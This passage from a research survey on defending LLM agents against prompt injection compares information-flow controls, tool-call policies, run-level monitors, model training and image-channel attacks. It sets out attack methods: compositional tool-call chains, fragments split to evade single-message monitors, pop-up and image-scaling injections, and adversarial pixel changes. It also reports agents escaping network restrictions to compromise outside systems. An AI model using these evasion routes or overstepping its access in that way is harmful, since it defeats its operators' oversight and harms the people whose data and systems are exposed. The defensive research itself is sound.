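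FIDES also limits how much information a quarantined model can pass to the planner. The planner specifies a type for the answer, and the system forces the model's output to fit it. The label records this type, and the types are ordered by how much information they can carry, from a Boolean (true or false) through a fixed list of options to free text. A policy can then accept a Boolean from an untrusted source but reject free text from the same source. In the expense assistant, the quarantined model could read the print shop's page and report only whether it gives a registration number.

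Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They found that 152 attacks succeeded against a basic planner without policy checks, while none succeeded against either planner with the checks in place. The set-up partly explains this result, because the researchers labelled a field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company deploying FIDES would not have a list of the fields that attacks use. The researchers also discounted three attacks on FIDES that AgentDojo had scored as successful, reasoning that the policy had blocked or permitted the action as intended.

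Utility loss varied with the kind of work. The last column gives the share of tasks where the right next step depends on what the agent reads.

| Tasks | Basic planner, no checks | Basic planner, with checks | FIDES, with checks | Next step depends on data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
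| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

FIDES regained some of the performance that the basic planner lost to the checks, except on the travel tasks, where GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised the travel figure from 41% to 68%. With the checks switched off, FIDES with o1 did only 6.3% worse than a basic planner with o1. Better models can therefore avoid most of the performance loss caused by the variables, but they can't complete a task that the policy forbids.

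FIDES can also use many tokens, because it calls the planner again at every step. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL and FIDES to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The token overhead was 1.88 times for the CaMeL version and 29.6 times for the FIDES version.

### Rules for each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks only an agent's tool calls and leaves its internal design unchanged. A policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid a tool when its arguments meet certain conditions. For the expense claim, a rule might allow a payment only to the employee's account. A payment to any other account matches no rule, so Progent blocks it and returns an error. The agent can then continue with the rest of the task.

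A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything untrusted, and may propose changes as the agent learns more. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*). A solver, a program that settles such logical questions, checks this condition. Any change that would allow a new call requires approval, so an attacker who fools the model that writes the policies can get no new permissions unless someone approves them.

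On AgentDojo, Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% and largely preserved utility. Only 6% of the policy changes would have allowed new calls, but the main test approved all of these automatically to represent a careless user. The guarantee applies only between approvals, so the 1.0% depended on the language model's judgement as well as on the solver. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, attack success fell to 0%. These tests used a fixed set of attacks, but independent researchers have since tested Progent with attacks that adapt to it.

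Shi and colleagues also report a fall from 70.3% to 3.9% on Agent Security Bench. This is weaker evidence, because Bhagwatkar and colleagues traced most of GPT-4o's apparent vulnerability there to the benchmark forcing the attacker's tools on the agent.

Rules about tool calls are less useful when one tool can do almost anything. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and a CaMeL-style control to agents that work through a command shell, and tested each on 200 combinations of attack and task with five models. Neither control reduced attack success by a clearly measurable amount, and Progent reduced utility by 64% to 75% on three of the four models with utility data. These results apply only to those adaptations, but they are what one would expect if a policy permits "run a command" without any way to determine what the command will do.

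### Reusing results and releasing single values

Two designs from 2026 try to make strict control more practical. Girrens and Wang describe one of them, SPA, which is for assistants that remember earlier work. In their example, a user asks an agent to retrieve an invoice on Monday and pay it on Tuesday. If the agent rereads the stored invoice while planning on Tuesday, it could follow an instruction planted there, even if it didn't on Monday. SPA therefore shows the planner only a description of each stored result, such as its format and purpose. It restores the value itself, with its original label, during execution.

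Later requests successfully reused a stored result in 89.9% of the cases where one was available. Within a single request, though, SPA is stricter than FIDES. It checks the whole plan before any tool runs and never revises it. With the label checks on, no attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, but utility fell from 53.0% to 29.0%, mainly because many ordinary tasks use outside data in an action.

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) relaxes the rules more directly. Suppose a programming agent reads an error log that anyone can write to. The log may legitimately be used to identify the file that failed, but it should not determine which tool runs or whether a change is marked as approved. Santos-Grueiro uses the term "authority laundering" for cases where a value that should only be evidence gains the power to direct an action.

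The remedy is a typed release, in which trusted code checks a single value from untrusted text and approves it for one named field. For example, a file path from the log can fill the path field and nothing else. Before the action runs, a gate also checks that the system has authorised both its exact effect, such as a specific code change, and its timing. Otherwise, the agent might use permitted values to repeat an action that should happen only once.

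In 400 programming episodes, the agent safely completed 231 tasks, and no unauthorised action took effect. In 73 of the other episodes, the system couldn't parse the model's output, and in 61 it never authorised the proposed action. In the remaining 35, it authorised the action, but the action didn't complete the task. Many of the failures therefore came from unreliable formatting rather than the security rules, and better models may reduce them.

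### The model as an untrusted component

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, by researchers at Google, three universities and several companies, gives the fullest statement of this position. It compares an agent's model to a program running on an operating system. The operating system checks every request the program makes, so security doesn't depend on the program being trustworthy. In the same way, software outside the model should enforce the rules, whether a forbidden action results from an attack, a mistake or the model's own aims.

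The paper accepts that more robust models let fewer attacks through. But it argues that they can't be the only barrier, because natural-language instructions are ambiguous and small changes to a model's input can change its behaviour. Explicit rules can be read and analysed. Unlike retraining a model, making a rule stricter is guaranteed not to permit anything the old rule prevented.

One objection is that capable agents will break out of whatever contains them. In an incident the paper discusses, OpenAI's agents used a shared software package service to get around network restrictions during internal evaluations with some safeguards disabled. They then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The restrictions had covered direct connections but not requests that the package service made on the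 agents' behalf. The paper attributes the incident to this incomplete mediation and denies that it discredits containment. That is fair, but the incident also shows that a leading laboratory can overlook a way out when it sets the restrictions.

### Who decides what to trust

A company can easily assign initial labels to its payroll system (trusted) and the open web (untrusted), but an inbox is harder to label. Costa and colleagues used an email's sender and recipients to infer who may read it, although someone might have shared it more widely. Mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that this establishes where a message came from, not whether it is safe. Costa and colleagues also suggest that a system might mark a document as trusted once an injection classifier has passed it, but the guarantee would then be only as reliable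 as the classifier.

Labelling each source as either trusted or untrusted is too crude, as the expense assistant's policy collection shows. If the collection is untrusted, the rule about claims over €200 can't trigger a supplier check, but if it is trusted, anyone who can edit it can redirect payments. It is more sensible to let a policy passage require a check but never supply a payee.

Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, build a system around this idea. Each field of an action can be filled by only one kind of source. The system labels sources by position, so a user's message counts as the user's intent and a tool's response never does. If a user asks an agent to extract tables from a PDF and file a report in a named code repository, the PDF can supply the contents of the tables but not the name of the repository. This also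 keeps the agent from accidentally using a table heading as the repository's name. When the researchers replayed recorded events and treated all sources alike, the checker accepted 94% of the actions it should have refused. The results are preliminary, and the researchers have not yet tested attacks on the labelling.

Developers also have to write the policies. *MetaPI* (2026) notes that CaMeL's default policy allows every tool call, so a developer who writes no policy gets only the protection of the fixed plan. A strict policy can block legitimate actions. In a small test with 20 pairs of tasks and attacks, *aiAuthZ* (2026) found that a list of approved payees reduced utility without attack from 100% to 80%, because it blocked a legitimate first payment to someone new. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested CaMeL on the paper's own benchmark, with policies and field-by-field labels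 written for the test. Attack success stayed between 1% and 2%, but the agents completed only about 14% of their tasks.

A language model could write the policies, as in Progent, but it might misunderstand what the user wants. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore calls for a way to verify that a formal policy matches the instructions it came from. No complete method exists, because instructions such as "don't share sensitive data" don't define what is sensitive. The remaining option is to ask the user, but Willison expects people to start clicking "OK" without reading if they are constantly asked for approval.

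### When the next step depends on the text

Some tasks require the agent to act on what it reads. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks ask the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it, and FIDES blocks most of them by design. Engineering cannot fully remove this conflict, because the user has asked for untrusted text to direct the agent. A system can only limit what the text can make the agent do, for example by letting it select from a list of permitted actions. That works when a developer can foresee the useful actions, but it excludes much of what makes agents attractive for open-ended work.

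Even a narrow choice can affect whether an action happens. Suppose the expense assistant pays only if the supplier check succeeds. The payee and amount are trusted, but the website has influenced whether the payment happens. In SPA, every step inside an "if" inherits the condition's label, so the payment becomes untrusted and SPA rejects the plan. A FIDES policy can accept the condition because it carries only one bit. The FIDES rule is more practical for this claim, but it lets the print shop influence whether the company pays.

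Decisions can also leak secrets. If the assistant fetches a supplier's page only for claims over €200, a print shop that checks its visitor log learns something about the size of the claim. FIDES prevents secret data from flowing directly into a public message, but an observer can still draw conclusions from the agent's choices. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee but rejected it because it would in effect forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret.

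*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) shows that such leaks can be serious. In one attack, an outsider gives an agent a list that mixes true and invented private facts about someone and asks it to clean the list up. The agent deletes only the invented entries, so the outsider learns which facts are true without the agent writing any of them. The paper's defence, FlowSeal, intercepts every attempt to write or share something and has a separate model compare the proposed output with the protected records. That model never reads the outsider's conversation with the agent. On live Gmail and Notion accounts, this attack leaked 34.7% of the private items past an earlier defence and none past FlowSeal. FlowSeal still depends on a model's judgement, so it can't guarantee that nothing will leak.

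### False data in a permitted field

Restricting what a message can do doesn't make its contents true. In FIDES, a malicious email can still cause the quarantined model to return an empty summary. Progent isn't designed to prevent an attacker from persuading an agent to choose the attacker's product from several permitted ones. Santos-Grueiro notes that a change to a program can be properly authorised and still be wrong.

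In the expense assistant, a false registration number on the print shop's page would pass the one-bit check and release the payment. The assistant would have to look the number up in a register that the print shop can't edit to find out that it was false.

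## The case for judging whole runs and strengthening the components

A check at one interface would miss other problems besides the false registration number. Some researchers think the decisive information often isn't at any single interface. Some would therefore judge the whole run, meaning everything the system does between the user's request and its final action. Others would improve the models, since a planted instruction has no effect unless a model follows it.

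### Three acceptable messages

Suppose the expense assistant is allowed to look up an employee's claim limit in a payroll file that also lists the department's salaries. While handling the print-shop claim, the orchestrator sends three messages.

| Message | Why a check would accept it |
|---|---|
| To the payroll system: open the file | The assistant has permission, and it needs the claim limit |
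| To the company's file store: save the working notes, which include a copy of the file | The store is internal and may hold pay data |
| To the email tool: ask the print shop to confirm the receipt, with "claim notes" attached | The supplier check involves contacting the shop, and attachments are normal |

The print shop now has everyone's salary. Someone may have planted a request for the notes on its website, or the orchestrator may have attached them by mistake. A reader at the email tool could catch this leak by opening the attachment, but only if it recognised the figures as salaries, which would be harder if the table had no headings.

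Tests have produced many such sequences. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) presents 483 cases in which a user leads an agent through tool calls that look harmless until the last one. In one case, a few routine housekeeping requests lead the agent to destroy the only copy of an important document. The attacks succeeded 91.2% of the time on average across eight agents, though the attacker knew the tools and data in advance and could invent a history of earlier cooperation. Attackers without that knowledge did much worse. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) reports a similar pattern in agent skills, packages of instructions and code that an agent loads when needed. One type of attack almost never succeeded with isolated skills but succeeded more than 33% of the time with combined ones. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) had earlier shown, in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations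 of Safe Models*, that people can misuse models in combination even when each model is safe alone.

Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, prove a limit on any monitor that judges messages one at a time. Let *P*_attack and *P*_normal be the distributions of what the monitor observes in a single message, with and without an attack. Then

true positive rate − false alarm rate ≤ TV(*P*_attack, *P*_normal)

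TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of observations. A detector flags some set of observations. Its detection rate is the probability of that set under attack, and its false-positive rate is the probability of that set under normal traffic, so the two rates can't differ by more than TV. If TV is 0.02 and a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, it can catch at most 3% of attack messages, however capable it is.

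Hu and Wang tested this with a harmful program that the attacker had split among three reports. A detector supplied with AgentDojo distinguished crude fragments from harmless tool results fairly well, scoring 0.82 to 0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When each fragment resembled ordinary text, the score fell to about 0.5.

Showing a monitor the whole run was not enough to stop the attacks. One monitor received all the fragments together and blocked none of 50 attacks. A language model that tried to reconstruct the program blocked six. Only a monitor that knew how the attacker had encoded the program blocked all 50. A run-level monitor therefore needs to receive the run in a form that makes the harm visible.

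### From a log to a causal graph

Run-level monitors usually begin with spans, a format that engineers developed for tracing requests through large computer systems. In *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a span records one operation, such as a model call or a tool call, along with its start and end times, whether it succeeded, and a link to the operation that started it. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) adds the identity of each agent, the decisions of any guardrails and the messages between agents. A typical run in that paper has tens to a few hundred spans.

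Some tools, such as the one in *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026), score the record only after the run has finished. This can help a company explain a leak, but to prevent one, a monitor has to check each action before it takes effect.

Parent links show which operation started which, but the salary leak depends on what the orchestrator had already read. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, therefore build a graph of possible influence. They write *u* ≺ *v* if event *u* could have influenced event *v*, which they infer in three cases:

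- The same component produced *u* and later produced *v*.
- A component received message *u* before it produced *v*.
- Event *u* is a tool call and *v* is its result.

Chains of these links also count. If no chain connects two events, the monitor treats them as concurrent, whatever their order in the log.

A policy can then refer to an action's whole history. Palumbo and colleagues write policies in Datalog, a language for querying databases. Combining two of their examples gives a rule for the salary file:

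```
HasSecret(e) :- SensitiveInput(e).
HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), HasSecret(d).
Deny(a)      :- ExternalSend(a), HasSecret(a), not Approved(a).
```

The first two lines mean that an event carries a secret if it is a sensitive input or depends on an event that carries one. The third blocks any unapproved external message that carries a secret. In the example, the payroll file is a sensitive input, the notes depend on it, and the email depends on the notes, so the monitor blocks the email before the tool sends it. Rewording or encoding the salaries wouldn't get the email past the monitor, because the rule depends on what the orchestrator had read, not on how the email looks.

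The same breadth causes false alarms. Once the orchestrator has read the payroll file, every later email it sends outside the company depends on that file, even one asking about the shop's opening hours. FIDES has a similar difficulty with the label on its planner's context. One solution is a payroll tool that returns only the claim limit, so the orchestrator never receives the salaries.

Information-flow labels would also have stopped the leak if the file store had preserved them. Palumbo and colleagues report that on AgentDojo their system, FORGE, was about as secure as information-flow control and completed substantially more tasks. A full history also supports rules that have little to do with secrecy, such as paying each claim only once.

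### Rules over time

Temporal logic offers a compact way to write rules about order. The formula φ S ψ, read "φ since ψ", is true if ψ held at some point and φ has held at every step after it. The rule that nothing may leave the company after the assistant reads a secret, unless someone approves, becomes

send ⇒ (¬read S approve) ∨ ¬O read

where O read means that a read has happened at some point. Either the assistant has never read a secret, or someone has given approval since the last read. A monitor can enforce this with one bit of memory, which records whether there has been a read since the last approval.

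Many useful policies seem to be this simple. *Agentproof* (2026) examined 15 practical safety policies for agents and expressed all of them as rules that small state machines can check. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to systems that use MCP, recommends rules against reading a file and then sending data over the network without approval. It also recommends that users confirm the whole chain of calls, which would show the manager in our example where the attachment came from.

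*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to enforce rules such as identifying a customer before opening an order. A solver checks each tool call as the model writes it, and the model tries again if the call would break a rule. On customer-service tasks, conformance to the rules rose from 77.4% to 100% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% with GPT-5. Utility also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% with Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% with GPT-5. The rise in utility is more interesting, because a system that checks every call against the rules should reach 100% conformance.

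General-purpose assistants need different rules for each request. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present a system from Google in *Sapien*, in which a language model writes a policy from the user's request, as in Progent. The policy describes permitted sequences of calls, whereas Progent's rules apply to single calls. For the expense claim, the policy could allow only one email, sent to the employee's manager after the supplier check. A simple list of permitted tools would have to allow or forbid email for the whole task.

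Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker had complete control of the agent, then asked whether any permitted sequence would achieve the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, Sapien ruled out 93% to 95% of 949 attacks, depending on the model, compared with 83% to 87% for a list of tools. The difference was larger on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, where the attacks misused tools that the task required. Sapien ruled out 64.6% of those 212 attacks, and the list ruled out 32.4%. An agent restricted by Sapien completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than an unrestricted agent, and its average time on a Toolathlon task was 679 seconds, compared with 548 for the unrestricted agent.

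Of the Toolathlon attacks that Sapien didn't rule out, 84% depended on the meaning of text, usually text that the agent was supposed to write. A rule about sequences can require the assistant to email the manager after the supplier check, but it can't ensure that the email is accurate. *SciTrace* (2026) addresses meaning more directly by comparing the runs of scientific research agents with known dangerous patterns. Its check caught 78.8% of the unsafe runs in which another monitor had approved every individual call, but only 64.3% in information science, where the dangerous patterns involved data theft. Both figures cover only unsafe runs, so they don't show how often the check would interrupt safe ones.

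### Rules that span several agents

When several agents work at once, they may have different information when one of them makes a decision. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may merge a software patch only if a second agent has tested that version and a third has cleared it for security. The tester might find a new fault, and the first agent might merge the patch before the tester's message arrives. A log sorted by time would then show the fault before the merge, although the merging agent could not yet have had that information.

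Bollig's rules refer only to events that the deciding agent could have learned about. Each message carries the facts the rules need and counters that show how much of every other agent's history the sender knew. In the patch example, this tracking took 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. In a synthetic test with 32 agents, it added 17 kilobytes. The rules can show whether an agent acted properly on what it knew, but in the example they would still let the faulty patch through. For payments, a company might prefer a central monitor that receives the bad news first.

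Ferrando (2026) built a central monitor of this kind, AgenticRV, described in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*. It collects events from LangGraph (a framework for building agents), MCP and the Agent2Agent protocol, and converts them to a common format. Several monitors can then check the same run, each receiving only the fields it needs.

The first test used a scripted workflow for responding to computer faults. One monitor required approval and a recent backup before any repair, while another checked the destination and text of outgoing reports. Six of the 34 requests were unsafe. Each monitor alone let two of them through, but together they blocked all six without blocking any safe requests. In the second test, an agent obtained approval through LangGraph and sent a report through MCP, so the evidence and the action crossed different boundaries.

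| What the approval monitor received | Unsafe reports sent (of 6) | Safe reports blocked (of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph and MCP events, labelled by incident | 0 | 0 |
| The same events without the labels | 1 | 0 |
| MCP events only | 0 | 2 |

Without the labels, the monitor accepted approval for one incident as approval for another. With only the MCP events, it received no record of any approval, so it blocked everything.

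Ferrando's tests of Agent2Agent were more limited. Real client software, using a simulated connection, forwarded a permitted message and blocked a forbidden one before it left. No deployed remote agents took part, and a language model chose the actions in only four runs of the whole study. The results therefore show that a monitor can combine evidence from different boundaries, but not how many real attacks it would stop or how well it would handle failures that spread through a whole network of agents.

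### Training models to ignore planted instructions

Many of these safeguards would matter less if the subagent ignored the planted line when it read the print shop's page. Developers have tried two main ways of training models to do this.

The first is instruction-hierarchy training, which Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI described in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). It aims to make models follow the ranking that role tags are meant to encode, with tool results at the bottom. Wallace and colleagues generated training conversations in which lower-ranked text contained an instruction. The model learned to follow that instruction if it was compatible with the higher-ranked ones, and otherwise to respond as though it were absent.

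The second is preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. *SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) applies it to prompt injection. Each training example has an input *x* that contains a planted instruction, a good answer *y*₊ that completes the user's task, and a bad answer *y*₋ that follows the planted instruction. For the print shop, *y*₊ would report the shop's details and *y*₋ would declare the supplier verified. Developers can generate such pairs automatically by inserting an instruction from one example into the data of another. Training then minimises

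−log σ( β log [π(*y*₊|*x*) / π₀(*y*₊|*x*)] − β log [π(*y*₋|*x*) / π₀(*y*₋|*x*)] )

Here π is the probability the model gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability a frozen copy of the original model gives to it, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the good answer becomes more likely and the bad one less likely, relative to the original model. Training on good answers alone would not directly penalise the bad ones.

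The resistance trained into a component applies on every path, including ones the designers forgot to guard, which no boundary check can match. It also doesn't delay legitimate messages. Progress in ordinary models supports this approach too. In tests by Ma and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted AgentDojo's standard attack almost completely.

But the ranking is too simple for many agents. Wallace and colleagues treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as something to ignore, whereas the expense assistant has to follow the retrieved rule about claims over €200. A model trained strictly this way might report the rule without applying it.

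A model that behaves well alone may also stop doing so inside a larger system. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) describes a computer-use model that always refused the test tasks when it worked alone, but almost never refused as part of a multi-agent system. The study attributes the change to the orchestrator, which split each task into small steps that hid the task's purpose. In one case, the model followed the steps and ran a malicious script. Resistance to planted instructions wouldn't necessarily help, because the steps came from the orchestrator, whose instructions the model was supposed to follow.

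### A reply from the boundary side

People who favour boundary checks can reply that a run-level monitor depends on those checks. The record of a run consists mostly of what components logged at their interfaces. If the file store in the salary example didn't record who wrote the notes, a subagent could email them during a later run, and the graph would show no connection to the payroll file.

A log that looks complete can still mislead. *ExecWeave* (2026) points out that an application's span may record only that a tool reported doing something, which doesn't establish that it happened. The paper therefore adds observations from the operating system, though that is another boundary to monitor. Standard logs can also omit who delegated what authority to whom. According to *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), different delegations can leave identical records.

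Ferrando's own proof supports the reply. Its guarantee that a monitor prevents forbidden effects holds only if every effect passes through a checkpoint, the monitor judges each one against an accurate history, and its decision to block is enforced. The first condition, known as complete mediation, makes a run-level monitor largely a boundary monitor that keeps a history. Checking single messages is still not enough, because the salary leak is visible only in that history.

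The objection to training is that it offers no guarantee. It makes a model less likely to comply with the kinds of attack its developers anticipated, but it doesn't limit what other text might make the model do. In an example from Kamath and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed at something simpler than resisting a hidden attack. The system prompt told it to refund purchases only to the original payment method or a gift card, but when a customer insisted on another account, the model tried to send the money there. Tiffany and colleagues don't rely on training even for the model that writes Sapien's policies, and normally keep untrusted text away from it.

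A stronger model is still better, because a well-trained subagent leaves fewer attacks for the monitors to catch, and a monitor that is a language model benefits from the same training. The dispute is about how much protection each measure provides and how far a company can rely on it.

### Where the three positions part

The choice between reading messages, restricting what they can do and looking beyond the boundaries depends on six questions.

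- **Is the channel readable?** A monitor that judges content needs text, typed fields or some way to interpret the numbers that an image encoder sends. Restrictions based on a message's source can work without reading it.
- **Is harmful content distinguishable from harmless content?** If the two look alike in every message, Hu and Wang's limit applies and a better reader won't help. A false policy document may look exactly like a true one.
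- **Does everything cross the check?** An unrecorded path defeats a restriction and leaves a gap in a causal graph, while a trained model may still resist an attack that arrives that way.
- **Do messages show whose authority they carry?** A rule that requires approval is only as good as the evidence of who gave it and for what.
- **Do the checks survive adaptive attackers?** Filters and trained models may fail against new wording, while fixed rules may leave harmful sequences that an attacker can find.
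- **What do the checks cost?** Each one can add delay, interrupt honest work or prevent useful tasks, and a company might examine only some messages or runs to save money.

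## Images and sound: can a monitor read what an encoder sends?

The channel that carries the photographed receipt is the hardest of the expense assistant's nine to monitor by reading, yet the orchestrator may take a payment amount from it.

### From pixels to visual tokens

LLaVA-1.5, an open model that researchers often use in security tests, has a simple version of this channel. Its image encoder is CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. The encoder divides a 336 by 336 pixel image into a 24 by 24 grid of squares and produces 1,024 numbers for each square. *The Security Threat of Compressed Projectors in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that the projector then converts each list into 4,096 numbers, the length of the language model's word embeddings. Researchers call the 576 resulting lists visual tokens.

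In notation adapted from Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, the language model's input is then

x = [*P*(v₁), …, *P*(v₅₇₆), e₁, …, eₙ]

where vᵢ is the encoder's output for square *i*, *P* is the projector, and e₁ to eₙ are the embeddings of the text. Developers can build such a model cheaply by keeping the encoder and the language model fixed and training only the projector on pictures with captions. As a result, many systems contain the same encoder.

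Some models have more than one such channel. *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Qwen3-VL, a newer open model with a main projector and three others that feed visual information into the language model at different depths. A monitor that inspected only the main projector's output would miss what the others carry, so it would not achieve complete mediation.

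### A channel wider than the picture

The projector's small size can make this interface look narrow, but the figures for LLaVA-1.5 show the opposite.

| Stage | Contents | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 336 × 336 pixels, three colours, 8 bits each | 339 kilobytes |
| Encoder output | 576 lists of 1,024 numbers, 16 bits each | 1.2 megabytes |
| Projector output | 576 lists of 4,096 numbers, 16 bits each | 4.7 megabytes |

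The projector's output is about 14 times as large as the raw picture, but it contains no additional information about the picture. The encoder and projector always turn the same picture into the same array, so they can't produce more distinct arrays than there are possible pictures. The picture format allows 2 to the power of 2.7 million pictures, while the array format allows 2 to the power of 37.7 million arrays, so nearly all of those arrays can't come from any picture.

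An attacker who controls only the picture can therefore use at most 2.7 million bits, which is still over a hundred times the capacity of a 3,000-character report. An attacker who can write the array directly, as might happen when agents pass each other KV caches, can use the array's full, larger capacity.

### How much a monitor can read

A language model stores a table with one embedding for each token in its vocabulary, so software can convert a text embedding back to its token by looking it up. Visual tokens don't have to match any entry, because the projector learns to produce whatever numbers help the language model describe the picture. Those numbers usually fall between the entries.

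A monitor can still look up the vocabulary embedding nearest to each visual token. *LatentLens* reports that, across 15 models, this gave an interpretable result for 32% of visual tokens, while a method based on the model's output vocabulary did so for 24%. Krojer and colleagues' own method raised the figure to 68%. They ran about three million image captions through each language model, stored its internal representation of every word in context, and matched each visual token with the most similar stored words. For example, part of a picture of a tower might match "clocks" in a caption about a stone tower with gold clocks. Once the stored representations are loaded, the search takes about 29 milliseconds per image.

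So the channel is partly readable, and it would be practical for a monitor to read it. But Krojer and colleagues designed the method to study models, not to catch attackers. They counted a visual token as interpretable if at least one of its five closest words related to the picture, which is a much lower standard than recovering a sentence or an account number. The method also describes how the model represents the picture. If an attacker has altered a picture of a tank so that the model represents it as an ambulance, the closest word may well be "ambulance", which would not reveal the mistake.

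Where the monitor takes its readings also matters. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) points out that methods based on the output vocabulary can't show whether a meaning was already present in the projector's output or whether the language model added it later. Monitoring the interface requires telling these cases apart, because the meaning crossed the interface only in the first.

### Instructions written in the picture

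The simplest attack puts readable words in an image, such as a line on the receipt telling the assistant to approve the claim. *SnapGuard* (2026), which presents a detector for agents that browse the web through screenshots, distinguishes such instructions from subtle pixel changes that carry no readable message. Software can extract words from an image and pass them to the text filters described earlier. Those filters still have their weaknesses, and an image can also omit the information that would expose the attack.

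Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, using ordinary-looking pop-ups, such as a notice that the user's session had expired. Each pop-up's button led to a fake sign-in page, a request for permissions or a harmful download, but the screenshot didn't show its destination. Two agents were tested, both running on the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B. One received only screenshots, and the other also received a list of the page's clickable elements. After the attacker revised the pop-ups using feedback from each defence, the attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average against both agents. Several of the same defences had stopped nearly all of an older set of attacks, in which the pop-ups openly stated the harmful task.

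When the researchers retrained one detector on their attack pages, it stopped all of the unrevised attacks, but its false alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for the screenshot agent and 76.7% for the other. A real sign-in notice and a fake one can look alike, and then Hu and Wang's limit on single-message monitors applies. The browser, however, has the button's destination, which no analysis of the screenshot could recover. A rule can check that destination before the agent follows the link.

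Looking for crude or out-of-place graphics doesn't help much either. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested five agents that operate phone apps. All were vulnerable, and how realistic an injected message looked did not predict whether it worked. The test used single screenshots, so it shows that the agents would take a harmful step but not that they would complete a longer attack.

### Checking the wrong image

Even a monitor that reads images perfectly fails if it inspects a different image from the one the model receives. Many systems shrink large pictures before encoding them. If a system reduces a 12-megapixel phone photograph of the receipt to 336 by 336 pixels, each remaining pixel represents about 106 original ones. Someone who knows how the system combines pixels can prepare a picture that looks harmless at full size but shows a written instruction once shrunk.

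Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) demonstrated this on several products, including Google Assistant, Gemini's web interface and Vertex AI Studio, Google's tool for developers. In an attack on Gemini CLI, a command-line assistant, a user uploaded an ordinary-looking image, and the assistant sent the user's calendar data to the attacker. The assistant was connected to an MCP server that approved every tool call automatically by default. Vertex AI Studio displayed the large image, so even a careful user could not have noticed the instruction.

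The system should therefore run its check after the last transformation, or repeat it there. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking images. If a system must transform an image, it should show the user the version that the model will receive. The company considers the strongest defence to be a rule that text in an image should never trigger a sensitive tool call without the user's explicit confirmation. This rule works even when every check on the image has failed. A talk on the same work, Black Hat Europe's *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), extends the problem to audio processing.

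### Moving the embedding with small pixel changes

Another kind of attack needs no words at all. The attacker changes many pixels slightly, so that the picture looks the same to a person but its embedding resembles that of a different picture. Let *E* be the encoder, *x* the original image, *x*ₜ an image with the meaning the attacker wants, and δ the change to the pixels. One common version of the attack looks for the δ that maximises the cosine similarity

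cos(*E*(*x* + δ), *E*(*x*ₜ)) = *E*(*x* + δ) · *E*(*x*ₜ) / (‖*E*(*x* + δ)‖ ‖*E*(*x*ₜ)‖)

subject to |δₖ| ≤ ε for every pixel value *k*. The similarity is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The limit ε keeps the change hard to see, and researchers often set it to 8 or 16 of the 255 brightness levels.

Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, tested a version that uses squared distance instead of cosine similarity. They attacked four small open models, allowing changes of up to 5% of the brightness range (about 13 levels). At least 93% of attempts to make the description wrong succeeded on every model. Attempts to make the model describe a particular, randomly chosen picture succeeded much less often, and the results varied more between models. With the same limit, 41% succeeded on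 Granite-Vision but only 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision. Larger changes raised the highest rate to 47%, while the rate for Phi-3.5-Vision stayed at about 2%.

An attack on a receipt would need more precision, because the model should still recognise the receipt and misread only the total. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) worked on attacks of this kind in *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector*. In one example, they changed a model's answer about the colour of a pedestrian's coat without changing its answers about the road.

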